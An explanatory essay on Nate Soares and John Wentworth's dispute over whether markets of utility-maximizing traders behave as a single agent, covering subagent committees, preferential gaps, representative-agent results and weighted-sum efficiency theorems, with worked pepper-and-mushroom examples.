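# Nate Soares and John Wentworth on whether markets of agents act as one agent

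## Wentworth's 2019 argument that a market has no utility function

Economists and AI researchers often model a system as an agent, meaning that its choices maximize a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued that a financial market does not fit this model, even if every trader in it does and even though nobody can trick the market out of its money. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, answered that sufficiently capable traders would find ways to act as one agent. In March 2023 Soares published a reworked version of their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

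Wentworth's side of the dispute goes back to *Why Subagents?*, his 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, and to a question about preferences that decision theorists had debated for decades.

### Cycles and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard definitions, which start from a single relation, "at least as good as". A person prefers X to Y if they consider X at least as good as Y but do not consider Y at least as good as X. They are indifferent if they consider each at least as good as the other. If they consider neither at least as good as the other, they have no ranking of the pair, and their preferences are incomplete. Completeness is the assumption that no such pairs exist.

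Circular preferences are a different problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives a pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Just before a mushroom slice arrives, the diner pays a penny to get pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom, and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person making them but together leave that person worse off. No utility function could produce these choices, because it would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, which is impossible.

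A diner who foresaw the whole series of trades would stop at the pineapple. But the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a different order of offers catches even a diner with foresight. Suppose the diner holds the mushroom slice and knows that three offers are coming, and that accepting any of them ends the series. The first is to pay a penny and keep the mushroom, the second is to swap it for onion, and the third is to swap it for pineapple. The diner would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would lead to pineapple. The diner prefers onion to pineapple and would therefore accept the second offer, so refusing the first would lead to onion. If the diner's preference for mushroom over onion is worth at least a penny, the diner pays the penny, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the same slice for free.

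People use coherence arguments to try to draw a general conclusion about agents from cases like this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes the usual form of these arguments before attacking it. The first premise is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy beats, unless its choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility (utility averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow such strategies. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as expected utility maximizers.

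The pizza cycle supports only part of this. Ruling out cycles stops anyone from ranking three toppings in a circle, but it does not require anyone to rank every pair of toppings, as completeness requires. Gustafsson treats the two requirements separately and needs a more elaborate argument for completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory that does without completeness. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected that it argues for transitivity, the axiom that cycles violate, but skips completeness, which the reader found much harder to accept.

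A missing preference is easy to confuse with indifference because the person favors neither option in both cases. Gustafsson distinguishes them by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the orange if a penny is added to it, but for someone who has no ranking of the two, the penny may well make no difference. Gustafsson calls this lack of a ranking a preferential gap, and Wentworth's argument is about what a system does when it faces one.

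### The pizza chooser and its committee

Wentworth's example is also a pizza eater. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and it prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it prefers whichever it already has, so it will not swap one for the other.

An indifferent eater would accept free swaps between mushroom and pepperoni in either direction. Wentworth's chooser refuses both swaps, so no one can lead it through a cycle of trades. Its behavior also doesn't fit any utility function over toppings. If either topping had higher utility, the chooser would give up the other to get it, and if the two had equal utility, it would be indifferent between them.

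A gap may not be this safe. Gustafsson describes someone who trades A for B across a gap, and then trades B for a slightly worse version of A across another. Neither trade looks irrational, yet the person ends up with a worse version of what they started with. Gustafsson also constructs a longer sequence of offers that, he argues, would force a loss on a rational person with gaps. In both cases he assumes that a person facing a gap may reasonably choose either option. Wentworth's chooser follows a fixed rule of keeping what it has, so it never makes the first trade. But the rule doesn't settle what the chooser should do when it holds plain cheese and has to pick between pepperoni and mushroom.

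Wentworth shows how to build what he calls a "weak" utility function by assuming that the chooser does rank the two toppings and that outsiders just don't know the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes cases like this, in which observation or reflection would uncover a complete ranking behind an apparently incomplete one. Wentworth orders the pizzas so that each comes after every pizza the chooser likes less, and uses each pizza's position as its utility. Cheese gets 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and both toppings 3. These numbers match every preference the chooser has, but they also rank mushroom above pepperoni, which the chooser does not. Giving mushroom 1 and pepperoni 2 would fit equally well and would invent the opposite preference.

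Wentworth's alternative is to imagine that the chooser is a committee of two, which changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushroom. Each is a subagent: a part of the larger system with a utility function of its own. Write the pepperoni member's utility first and the mushroom member's second, and the four pizzas become pairs of numbers:

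| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A member vetoes any change that lowers its own number. Moving from cheese to any other pizza, or from a single topping to both, lowers nobody's number, so the committee accepts all five of those changes. The first member vetoes moving from pepperoni to mushroom, which would lower its number from 1 to 0, and the second member vetoes the reverse. The committee therefore behaves just as the chooser does, and it has no hidden preference between the two toppings.

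The smallest committee that can reproduce the chooser's preferences has two members. A single member that gave pepperoni and mushroom different numbers would accept one of the swaps that the chooser refuses, and one that gave them equal numbers would not object to either swap. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of members the order dimension of the preferences. If a system has complete preferences, its order dimension is 1, and the committee is an ordinary agent.

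The two "weak" utility functions, each wrong alone, work together as a committee because they agree on five of the six pairs of pizzas and disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom. The same construction works for any finite list of options and any preferences without a cycle. For each pair X and Y that the system has no preference between, the committee includes one member who ranks X above Y and another who ranks Y above X, and every member respects all the preferences the system does have. The whole committee then approves exactly the changes the system wants. This is Wentworth's general claim, that a committee of utility maximizers with vetoes can represent any acyclic preferences. Some preferences require half as many members as there are options, and infinitely many options may require an infinite committee.

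The result shows only that a system with gaps in its preferences behaves as a committee would, not that it contains one. In a market, though, the members can be observed directly.

### Why a market has gaps

Wentworth needs path dependence to move from the pizza example to markets. A system is path-dependent if its present choices depend on how it reached its current state. He imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. An observer who didn't record where the traveler came from would see a preference for New York over Boston and also the reverse. That looks like a cycle, and a traveler whose preferences really were cyclic would pay to go back and forth.

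The cycle disappears once the description of each state includes the route. Each city becomes two states, so "New York, from DC" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are separate even though they look the same from outside. The traveler now prefers New York to Boston when coming from DC, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia, which is not a cycle. The traveler has no preference between the two New York states and could not act on one, since nobody can change where they came from. Removing the cycle has left gaps in the traveler's preferences, so the committee construction applies here too. It needs only two members, who agree on the order of New York and Boston for each route. One ranks both DC states above both Philadelphia states, and the other does the reverse.

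Wentworth calls this kind of internal variable hidden state, and he argues that in a market the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose one series of events makes the cautious traders rich, and another makes the daring ones rich. Prices might be the same in both cases, but the traders as a group will hold a different portfolio because different people have the money. An outsider who looked only at prices would see the same market make different choices, and no single utility function over what the outsider can see would account for them. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning a single utility maximizer whose choices match those of the whole market.

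Wentworth states this as an established result and does not prove it in the post. Soares later made up a worked example for the dialogue, in which two traders own peppers and mushrooms. The post does explain how the wealth distribution produces gaps. Moving between two distributions of the same total wealth, in either direction, makes at least one trader poorer, and that trader will refuse. So the two distributions are related just as pepperoni and mushroom are for the pizza chooser, and the market stays with whichever it has. In Wentworth's words, the traders "will never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth amongst themselves."

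Here each trader is a committee member with a veto. The traders accept an outsider's deal if they can trade among themselves to divide it up so that none of them is worse off. If someone offers cash for a block of shares, for example, the shares could come from different owners, who could split the cash in different ways. The outsider sees the same sale in each case, but the traders' wealth is distributed differently afterward, which may affect which deals they accept later.

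The argument depends heavily on the word "never". Traders do not hand each other money for no reason, but they might be able to agree to share the gains from deals that one of them would otherwise veto. Soares later challenged the argument on this point.

### What the argument predicts, and what it leaves out

Wentworth expects such systems to be common outside markets too. A trading firm that competitors can drain of money goes bankrupt, and an organism that wastes food by cycling through the same choices leaves fewer offspring, so selection removes cyclic preferences. But Wentworth argues that selection usually doesn't act on path dependence itself, so there is no reason to expect path dependence to disappear. He concludes that almost anywhere researchers model something as an agent with a utility function, they could use a committee instead. This seems right as long as the only losses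 that matter are the ones a money pump causes. If a system also falls behind by turning down certain gains, selection might work against gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth applies the idea to people. Human behavior looks highly path-dependent, so he hypothesizes that in most situations it approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers. That would give some theoretical support to the old idea that a mind consists of parts with competing wants which negotiate over what to do. He imagines that an AI could someday test this by calculating the preferences in a human brain from a scan of all its connections. He suspects that neither a single optimizer nor several negotiating optimizers is a complete picture, but he would bet that the AI would find something closer to the second.

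The veto is the shakier part of this argument. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader asked whether a majority or plurality of subagents might be enough to decide, for instance, what reaches a person's conscious attention. To this reader, unanimity seemed to better describe an unusually unified mind. Another reader replied that the unanimity need not be literal. On any given decision, some subagents are strong enough to block it, and if one ignores the others, these subagents look like a committee with vetoes. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because one can choose after the fact which subagents to count.

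Wentworth himself pointed to a bigger gap in the argument. It covers only choices with certain results, such as which pizza to eat or which city to live in, but real traders buy and sell things whose value nobody knows yet. He conjectured that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers (members who assign probabilities to outcomes and update them on evidence) could represent any path-dependent system that nobody can exploit. He called this "a wide-open problem" and had not started work on it.

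Part of the answer already existed in economics. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok studied incomplete preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with stated odds. They proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory and the set of prizes is a compact metric space. Such a set of utility functions is close to a veto committee for gambles. But Dubra and colleagues assume the axioms, whereas Wentworth wanted to start from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. Their lotteries also have stated odds, while traders in a market often disagree about the odds, which is one of the main reasons they trade.

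## The dialogue's first dispute: what a market's hidden state shows

The dialogue combines two conversations that took place more than a year before Soares published it. Wentworth first argued his case against Yudkowsky in a public debate, and he and Soares continued the argument the next morning. Soares wrote both speakers, "J" and "N", in his own words and made up the numerical examples for Wentworth's side. When Soares asked for comment, Wentworth replied that the dialogue had not misrepresented his views in any important way. One of the calculations contains a mistake by Soares.

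### Weak and strong efficiency

Wentworth says the coherence arguments are missing a step. If nobody can run a money pump on a system, that shows only that the system has what the dialogue calls weak efficiency. To have a utility function, the system must also be strongly efficient, meaning it never passes up a guaranteed gain.

Suppose a stranger offers a system one pepper for one of its mushrooms, then two mushrooms for one pepper, and the system refuses both offers. It has lost nothing, so this is not a money pump, but accepting both would have left it with the same number of peppers and one more mushroom. Wentworth argues that a system with a utility function would accept at least one of the offers. If it refused the first because it values a mushroom at least as highly as a pepper, it should accept two mushrooms for a pepper.

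This reasoning assumes that the system has some use for mushrooms, as one reader of the dialogue pointed out. It also matters whether the system uses the two goods together. A cook who has five peppers and five mushrooms, and whose only dish takes one of each, could make one fewer dish after either trade alone. The cook would therefore refuse either offer if it came alone, despite having a perfectly good utility function. The original example works if the rate at which the system would swap one good for the other barely changes during the trade, or if the system knows that both offers are coming.

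Soares agrees that being safe from money pumps does not guarantee a utility function. He admits that he sometimes says "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for a larger set of conditions, which he has not always kept apart. But he doesn't concede that the difference matters much for AI. He expects that any AI system powerful enough to end the period of acute danger would not pass up free goods.

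Soares concedes more on a related question. He uses two terms defined in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an online reference article. A system is epistemically efficient if people cannot expect to make better predictions than it does, and instrumentally efficient if they cannot expect to think of a better strategy for it, given its preferences and options. Soares first says he never claimed that an epistemically efficient system must be an optimizer, only that a good enough optimizer will be epistemically efficient. He later decides that this missed something, and that a system made up of optimizers, such as a market, should look instrumentally coherent too.

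That leaves a real disagreement about which systems are strongly efficient. Wentworth still holds his 2019 view that competition gives systems no strong reason to avoid path dependence. Soares thinks there is an obvious reason, because path dependence makes a system miss certain gains and competent traders would not accept that. Wentworth's evidence is a market with two traders.

### Peppers and mushrooms

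Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log10(p) + log100(m), and Bob's is log100(p) + log10(m). Because these utilities are logarithmic, each doubling of a good adds the same amount of utility, however much the trader already has. Since log100 of a number is half its log10, doubling her peppers adds twice as much to Alice's utility as doubling her mushrooms, and the reverse is true for Bob.

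The market price in the example is three peppers for one mushroom. At that price, Alice stops trading when one more mushroom would add three times as much utility as one more pepper. An extra pepper adds about 1/(p × ln 10), and an extra mushroom adds about 1/(m × ln 100), or 1/(2m × ln 10). So she stops when 1/(2m) = 3/p, which means she holds six peppers for every mushroom (p = 6m). The same calculation for Bob gives 1.5 peppers per mushroom. These two figures are swapped in the dialogue because Soares multiplied by ln 10 and ln 100 instead of dividing by them.

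The error undermines the example. In the dialogue, an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. Both answers are right for those holdings, but the holdings are not an equilibrium. With 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, Alice would value a mushroom at only three quarters of a pepper, so she would be trying to sell mushrooms at the market price of three. The outsider offers only 2.5 peppers per mushroom, and nobody would sell at that rate in a market where the price really is three, regardless of who is rich.

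Wentworth's point holds if the offer is more generous. The table shows how many peppers each trader would want in exchange for 10,000 mushrooms, starting from holdings that do fit the price.

| Who is rich | Peppers | Mushrooms | Peppers wanted for 10,000 mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 | 20,000 | more than about 49,700 |
| Bob | 30,000 | 20,000 | more than 90,000 |

Either trader would give up half of their mushrooms. To make up for that, Alice needs √2 times as many peppers, about 169,700 instead of 120,000. Bob cares more about mushrooms and needs four times as many, 120,000 instead of 30,000. An offer of 60,000 peppers therefore succeeds if Alice is rich and fails if Bob is, although the price is three in both cases.

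Even the repaired example doesn't show what Wentworth wants it to show, that the distribution of wealth matters by itself. The two markets contain different amounts of food, about 120,000 peppers in one and 30,000 in the other, and a single agent could accept an offer when it has plenty of peppers and refuse the same offer when it has few. To isolate the effect of distribution, the example needs the same total in both markets.

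Suppose the market contains 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and either Alice or Bob owns nearly all of them. A mushroom is worth half a pepper if Alice is the main owner and two peppers if Bob is. Alice would give a mushroom for a pepper, which would change the totals to 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms. Starting from those totals, Bob would make the opposite trade. No utility function over the totals can fit both choices, because it would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each to fit Alice's and below to fit Bob's.

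This version also connects the example to strong efficiency. When Bob is rich, he refuses to give up a mushroom for a pepper. When Alice is rich, a pepper is worth two mushrooms to her, so she refuses to give one up for one and a half mushrooms. Together, the two trades would have gained the pair half a mushroom. But an outsider can't turn the reversal into a money pump, because someone would first have to move nearly all of Alice's wealth to Bob, and Alice would not agree to that.

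### Choosing the right outcomes

Soares replies that Wentworth is describing the outcomes badly. He argues that nobody ever said traders with preferences over goods must combine into an agent with preferences over the same goods. The natural candidate is an agent with preferences over who gets what, which can value a gain of 25,000 peppers and a loss of 10,000 mushrooms differently depending on whether they happen to Alice or to Bob. An observer who looks only at totals will think the market has a hidden state, but Soares calls this "just an artifact of looking at the wrong outcome space."

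This reply fully resolves the reversal. "Alice has 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms" and "Bob has 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms" are different outcomes, so one can rank above its 100-and-100 counterpart and the other below. Anyone can remove a contradiction by describing outcomes in finer detail, but this distinction is justified because the traders care about who owns the food. Wentworth had made nearly the same move in 2019, when he split New York into two states according to where the traveler had come from.

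Even with this reply, the market in which Alice is rich and the one in which Bob is rich remain unranked, because whoever stood to lose would still veto the move. Describing outcomes in more detail turns an apparent cycle in the market's preferences into a gap. Wentworth says this in the dialogue, and it seems right as long as the traders can only accept or veto each offer separately.

The two men also seem to disagree about whether a market can choose its own distribution of wealth. In a comment on *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth had explained that he called the distribution internal because the market cannot choose it, even in principle, and not because outsiders can't see it, since they often can. He thought that letting the market choose it would break the market mechanism. In Soares's version, the distribution is part of what the market chooses. If traders can find ways to move wealth among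 themselves, Soares's description fits better, and the gaps might close.

### When a market has a representative agent

In a footnote, Soares admits that the example relies on different people being rich from the start. He has heard that other examples don't need this if the utilities aren't logarithmic, and that economists discuss them under the heading "non-existence of representative agents". Wentworth had told him that this stronger fact was the one he cared about in practice. Soares had not constructed such an example and asked readers for a simple one.

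The classic condition for a representative agent comes from the economist W. M. Gorman. As Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Gorman asked when a population's total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. This holds only if, at any given prices, everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob are far from meeting this condition. Alice spends two thirds of each extra dollar on peppers and Bob spends one third, so moving a dollar from Bob to Alice raises the demand for peppers. Real people differ at least this much, and Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, consider it fair to say that Gorman's representative almost never exists.

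They get a much more positive result by letting the representative depend on how income is divided. If each person's share of total income is fixed, and each person's preferences are homothetic (a richer person buys the same goods in the same proportions, only more of them), then the population's demand is exactly that of one consumer. Logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's qualify. If Alice has a share s of the income, their representative spends a fraction (1 + s)/3 of it on peppers. With 100 of each good, a mushroom is then worth (2 − s)/(1 + s) peppers, which is half a pepper when Alice has all the income, two when Bob does, and one when they split it equally. The market has a different representative for each division of income, and the hidden state is which representative it has.

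This partly explains why Soares's footnote makes an exception for logarithms, and betting markets provide another part of the explanation. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) studies bettors who follow the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm. Each round changes their wealth exactly as Bayes' law would change the probability that each of them is right. Suppose two bettors start with $50 each, and one always gives an event an 80 percent chance while the other gives it 40 percent. After one round in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, in either order, the first has $40 and the second $60. Wealth shifts between them, but the shifts only reflect the evidence, and the market as a whole behaves like one Bayesian reasoner.

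Without such preferences, the market can be much less orderly. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a theorem he proved with Koch, which shows that total demand can take almost any form even when people all have the same preferences and nearly the same income. As a group they may choose X when they could have had Y, and at other prices choose Y when they could have had X, which no single utility maximizer with a strict preference between the two would do. This can happen even though each person's share of income is fixed. The result comes close to what Soares asked for, although the theorem only shows that such economies exist and doesn't give a simple example. The assumption of fixed shares also favors orderly demand. In a market like Alice and Bob's, income is the value of what people own, so every change in price makes some of them richer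 relative to others. Kirman cites a result by Mantel that in such economies even homothetic preferences do not guarantee orderly demand.

*Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (Loi and Matta, 2026) shows a stranger kind of path dependence. Loi and Matta start with an economy that has several possible equilibrium prices and follow one of them as they slowly move goods back and forth among three consumers, keeping the totals and everyone's preferences fixed. When every consumer again owns exactly what they owned at the start, the price can end up at a different one of the possible equilibria. So even someone with a complete record of who owns what could not tell which price the path had led to. This requires at least three goods, so it cannot happen with peppers and mushrooms alone. Loi and Matta warn that they are tracing solutions to equations and do not predict which equilibrium a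 real market would reach, so their result does not by itself show that prices in real markets depend on the past.

None of this is quite a general proof of Wentworth's claim. Jackson and Yariv prove that only linear utilities, and so not logarithmic ones, allow a representative agent. But they require the representative to have the same type of utility function as the people it represents, and to match a weighted average of their utilities at every possible allocation, including ones that the traders would immediately trade away from. A market could fail that test and still act as if it maximized some other function. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, a reader who had searched the economics literature with a colleague reported finding no proof that markets in general lack a coherent utility function, and said that a bounty had not produced one either. For Alice and Bob, though, the case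 with equal totals is enough to prove that no utility function over totals exists.

Even if a market's total purchases match those of a single representative agent, that agent may not act on the traders' behalf. Kirman describes an example by Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of income and their combined choices match those of a single utility maximizer. The maximizer prefers one situation to another, but both people prefer the second.

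Households are a more promising model. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev point to work going back to Paul Samuelson in 1956 on households whose members redistribute income among themselves to maximize the household's welfare. Under mild assumptions, such a household behaves like a single agent even if its members want different things. Wentworth said the traders in a market would never redistribute income this way spontaneously.

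## The dialogue's second dispute: would capable traders pass up a certain gain?

Describing outcomes by who gets what removes the contradictions in the market's choices but not the gaps. Wentworth uses two more offers to show what the market loses because of these gaps. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both, although accepting both would have left it with two more peppers and the same number of mushrooms. Wentworth concludes that groups of agents are not agents.

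Soares denies that capable traders would pass up a certain gain. When Wentworth says it is a theorem that they would, Soares replies that it may be a theorem about the traders economists study, who in his view use broken decision theories. He thinks it is false of traders smart enough to use better ones.

### Paying for consent

In Soares's version, Alice and Bob accept both offers. Alice then has two more peppers than before, and Bob has gained two mushrooms and lost two. Alice gives Bob one pepper, so each of them has one more pepper than at the start.

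This works only if both offers arrive. If the first comes alone, Alice has lost a pepper and has nothing to share. But Bob can still give her peppers in return for agreeing. Suppose the offers are small compared with what the two own, and a mushroom is worth v peppers to each of them, as it will be once they finish trading with each other. The first offer is then worth 2v − 1 peppers to the pair and the second is worth 3 − 2v. These add up to 2, so at least one offer is worth taking whatever v is. If v is 1, Bob can take the two mushrooms in the first offer and give Alice 1.5 peppers, which leaves each of them half a pepper better off. In Soares's earlier example, where a mushroom trades for three peppers, they should take the first offer and refuse the second.

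Wentworth points out that Soares is assuming side trades at prices other than the market price, since Bob is paying Alice for her consent. Soares answers that capable traders would fight to set up channels for such trades. This is easy to believe of two people but harder with thousands, because each could hold out for a bigger payment.

### Agreeing before the offer arrives

Soares also argues that smart traders could do without side trades. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, he imagines that Alice and Bob cannot pay each other and are about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that costs them a dollar, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

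Soares assumes that the odds are common knowledge, meaning that Alice and Bob both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The example could still work if they disagreed a lot about the odds, since the deal is worth making for anyone who thinks their own chance of winning is above one in 1,000,001. Keeping the promise is harder, because once the offer that costs Bob a dollar arrives, he would be a dollar richer if he refused it. If Alice foresees this, she has no reason to rely on him.

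An enforceable contract would solve the problem, but Soares relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent asks which way of deciding works out best overall rather than which act is best at the moment. Bob accepts the loss because Alice would not have cooperated with someone she expected to refuse. This requires each to predict the other well, which AI systems might do by inspecting each other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, each bargainer is a program that receives information about the other's program, so it can commit on the condition that the other does too.

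Soares's general test is to ask whether everyone in the market could find some way to end up richer if they were all as smart as he is and determined to get more goods. If they could, he advises against betting that they won't. The test is useful for finding gains that a model has overlooked, but it doesn't prove that the traders can overcome every obstacle to collecting them.

### One set of weights

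A theorem supports Soares's side. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about all the probabilities and can toss coins to choose between joint policies. Each policy gives Alice some expected utility x and Bob some expected utility y, so it is a point on a graph. Tossing a coin between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so the set of reachable points is convex. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Efficient policies lie on the upper right edge of the set, and every point on that edge has a straight line through it with no reachable points beyond the line. The line has the equation wx + (1 − w)y = c, with w between 0 and 1, so every efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities. Conversely, a policy that maximizes such a sum is efficient if both weights are positive. If w is 1, Bob's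 utility has no weight, so a policy could waste his food and still maximize the sum.

For peppers and mushrooms, fixing w gives the pair a single utility function. Let P and M be their total peppers and mushrooms. The weighted sum is highest when Alice gets a fraction 2w/(1 + w) of the peppers and w/(2 − w) of the mushrooms, and Bob gets the rest. With the food divided this way, the sum equals, apart from a constant,

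((1 + w)/2) × log10(P) + ((2 − w)/2) × log10(M).

The pair therefore values a mushroom at ((2 − w)/(1 + w)) × P/M peppers. If w is one half, this is P/M, and the pair accepts any offer that increases P × M. Starting from 100 of each, Wentworth's first offer alone would raise the product from 10,000 to 10,098, and his second alone would raise it to 10,094. The pair would accept either, and accepting both would raise the product to 10,200.

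A pair with a fixed w, however, can accept a trade that leaves one member worse off, which a committee with vetoes would not. Suppose an outsider offers the pair 20 mushrooms for 10 peppers. The product rises to 10,800, so they accept. Alice's share goes from about 67 peppers and 33 mushrooms to 60 and 40, which she likes less because she cares more about peppers. If she had a veto, Bob would have to compensate her, and they would both come out ahead. But then she would own more of the total, which amounts to a higher w. After a series of such deals, w would depend on which offers came and in what order, and the market would be path-dependent again.

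So to become an agent, the traders have to do more than pay for consent one deal at a time. They also have to agree in advance to keep w fixed and to accept some losses for larger gains elsewhere. They have a reason to do so because, by the theorem, if w drifts with events whose probabilities they agree on, some other policy would have given at least one of them more expected utility and the other no less.

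### Harsanyi and Negishi

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a different argument for weighted sums of utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with fruit. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they want in either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them. Harsanyi assumes that if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for the group. If the group also ranks gambles by expected utility, and two coconuts count as zero, then the value of satisfying both people must equal the value of satisfying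 Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

Harsanyi's theorem can't settle the dispute between Soares and Wentworth, because it assumes that the group's preferences are complete. It describes what a group agent must look like if one exists. The efficiency argument supports Soares's side more, because it gives the members a reason to become a single agent.

Another objection concerns fairness. If Alice and Bob have a prize they can't divide, they may think it fairest to toss a coin. A weighted sum of their utilities never ranks the toss above both outcomes, so at best the group is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing the winner directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics, including Peter Diamond, reject the axiom of expected utility theory that rules out a preference for the toss.

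Markets can also produce the weights by themselves. Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the extra utility they would get from a little more income. For Alice and Bob, this makes w equal to Alice's share of the total wealth, which is why the pair values a mushroom the same as the representative agent does in the market with equal totals.

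Negishi's weights describe one equilibrium, and a different division of wealth would change them. But in what economists call complete markets, traders can insure themselves in advance against every event that might make one of them richer or poorer, so a single set of weights covers all of those events. Soares's conclusion therefore holds for traders with ordinary decision theories if they have enough kinds of insurance and courts to enforce it.

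Real markets lack many kinds of insurance. *A social welfare function characterizing competitive equilibria of incomplete financial markets* (Tirelli and Turner, 2008) reports that when some financial markets are missing, the weighted-sum result fails and, for almost every initial division of goods, every equilibrium is inefficient. This supports both Wentworth's description of existing markets and Soares's belief that their traders are missing gains.

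### When the traders disagree about the odds

The theorem assumes that traders share beliefs, but often they don't. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what efficient policies look like without that assumption, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. A robot will divide the cake once it sees the color. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

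Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the color cannot follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person regardless of color.

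Critch and Russell prove that an efficient robot must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the robot's observations. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and Alice gets the cake. The weights shift toward whoever predicted better, as wealth does among the Kelly bettors.

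One can still describe this robot as a single agent, though a strange one. It acts as if a coin toss had decided whether it lives in Alice's world, where only Alice's utility counts, or in Bob's, where only Bob's does. Critch and Russell recognize that the arrangement also depends on commitment, because Bob would like to cancel the deal once the cake turns out to be red. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, since each might take the other's confidence as evidence.

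### Who sets the weights?

Wentworth objects in the dialogue that the traders cannot simply maximize total utility, because a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten changes none of her choices, but it changes the sum. If the pair had been using equal weights, Alice's effective weight would rise from 1/2 to 10/11. With equal totals of mushrooms and peppers, the pair's value for a mushroom would then fall from one pepper to about 0.57. In a comment on *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* (West, 2020), Johannes Treutlein adds that, depending on the units, maximizing the sum can leave someone worse off than with no deal.

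Soares agrees that utilities alone can't determine the weights. The traders also need some idea of what each of them considers fair. In a footnote, he hopes for standard solutions and suggests one for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. He says a natural fair point gives each player a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals. Changing the units of utility does not move this point.

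But the rule can waste money. Suppose two people are splitting $10, and one has linear utility while the other's utility is the square root of the money. The first person gets half of their maximum utility from $5. The second person's maximum utility is √10, and they get half of that, about 1.58, from only $2.50. The rule leaves the other $2.50 undivided, which is the kind of certain gain that Soares says capable agents would not pass up.

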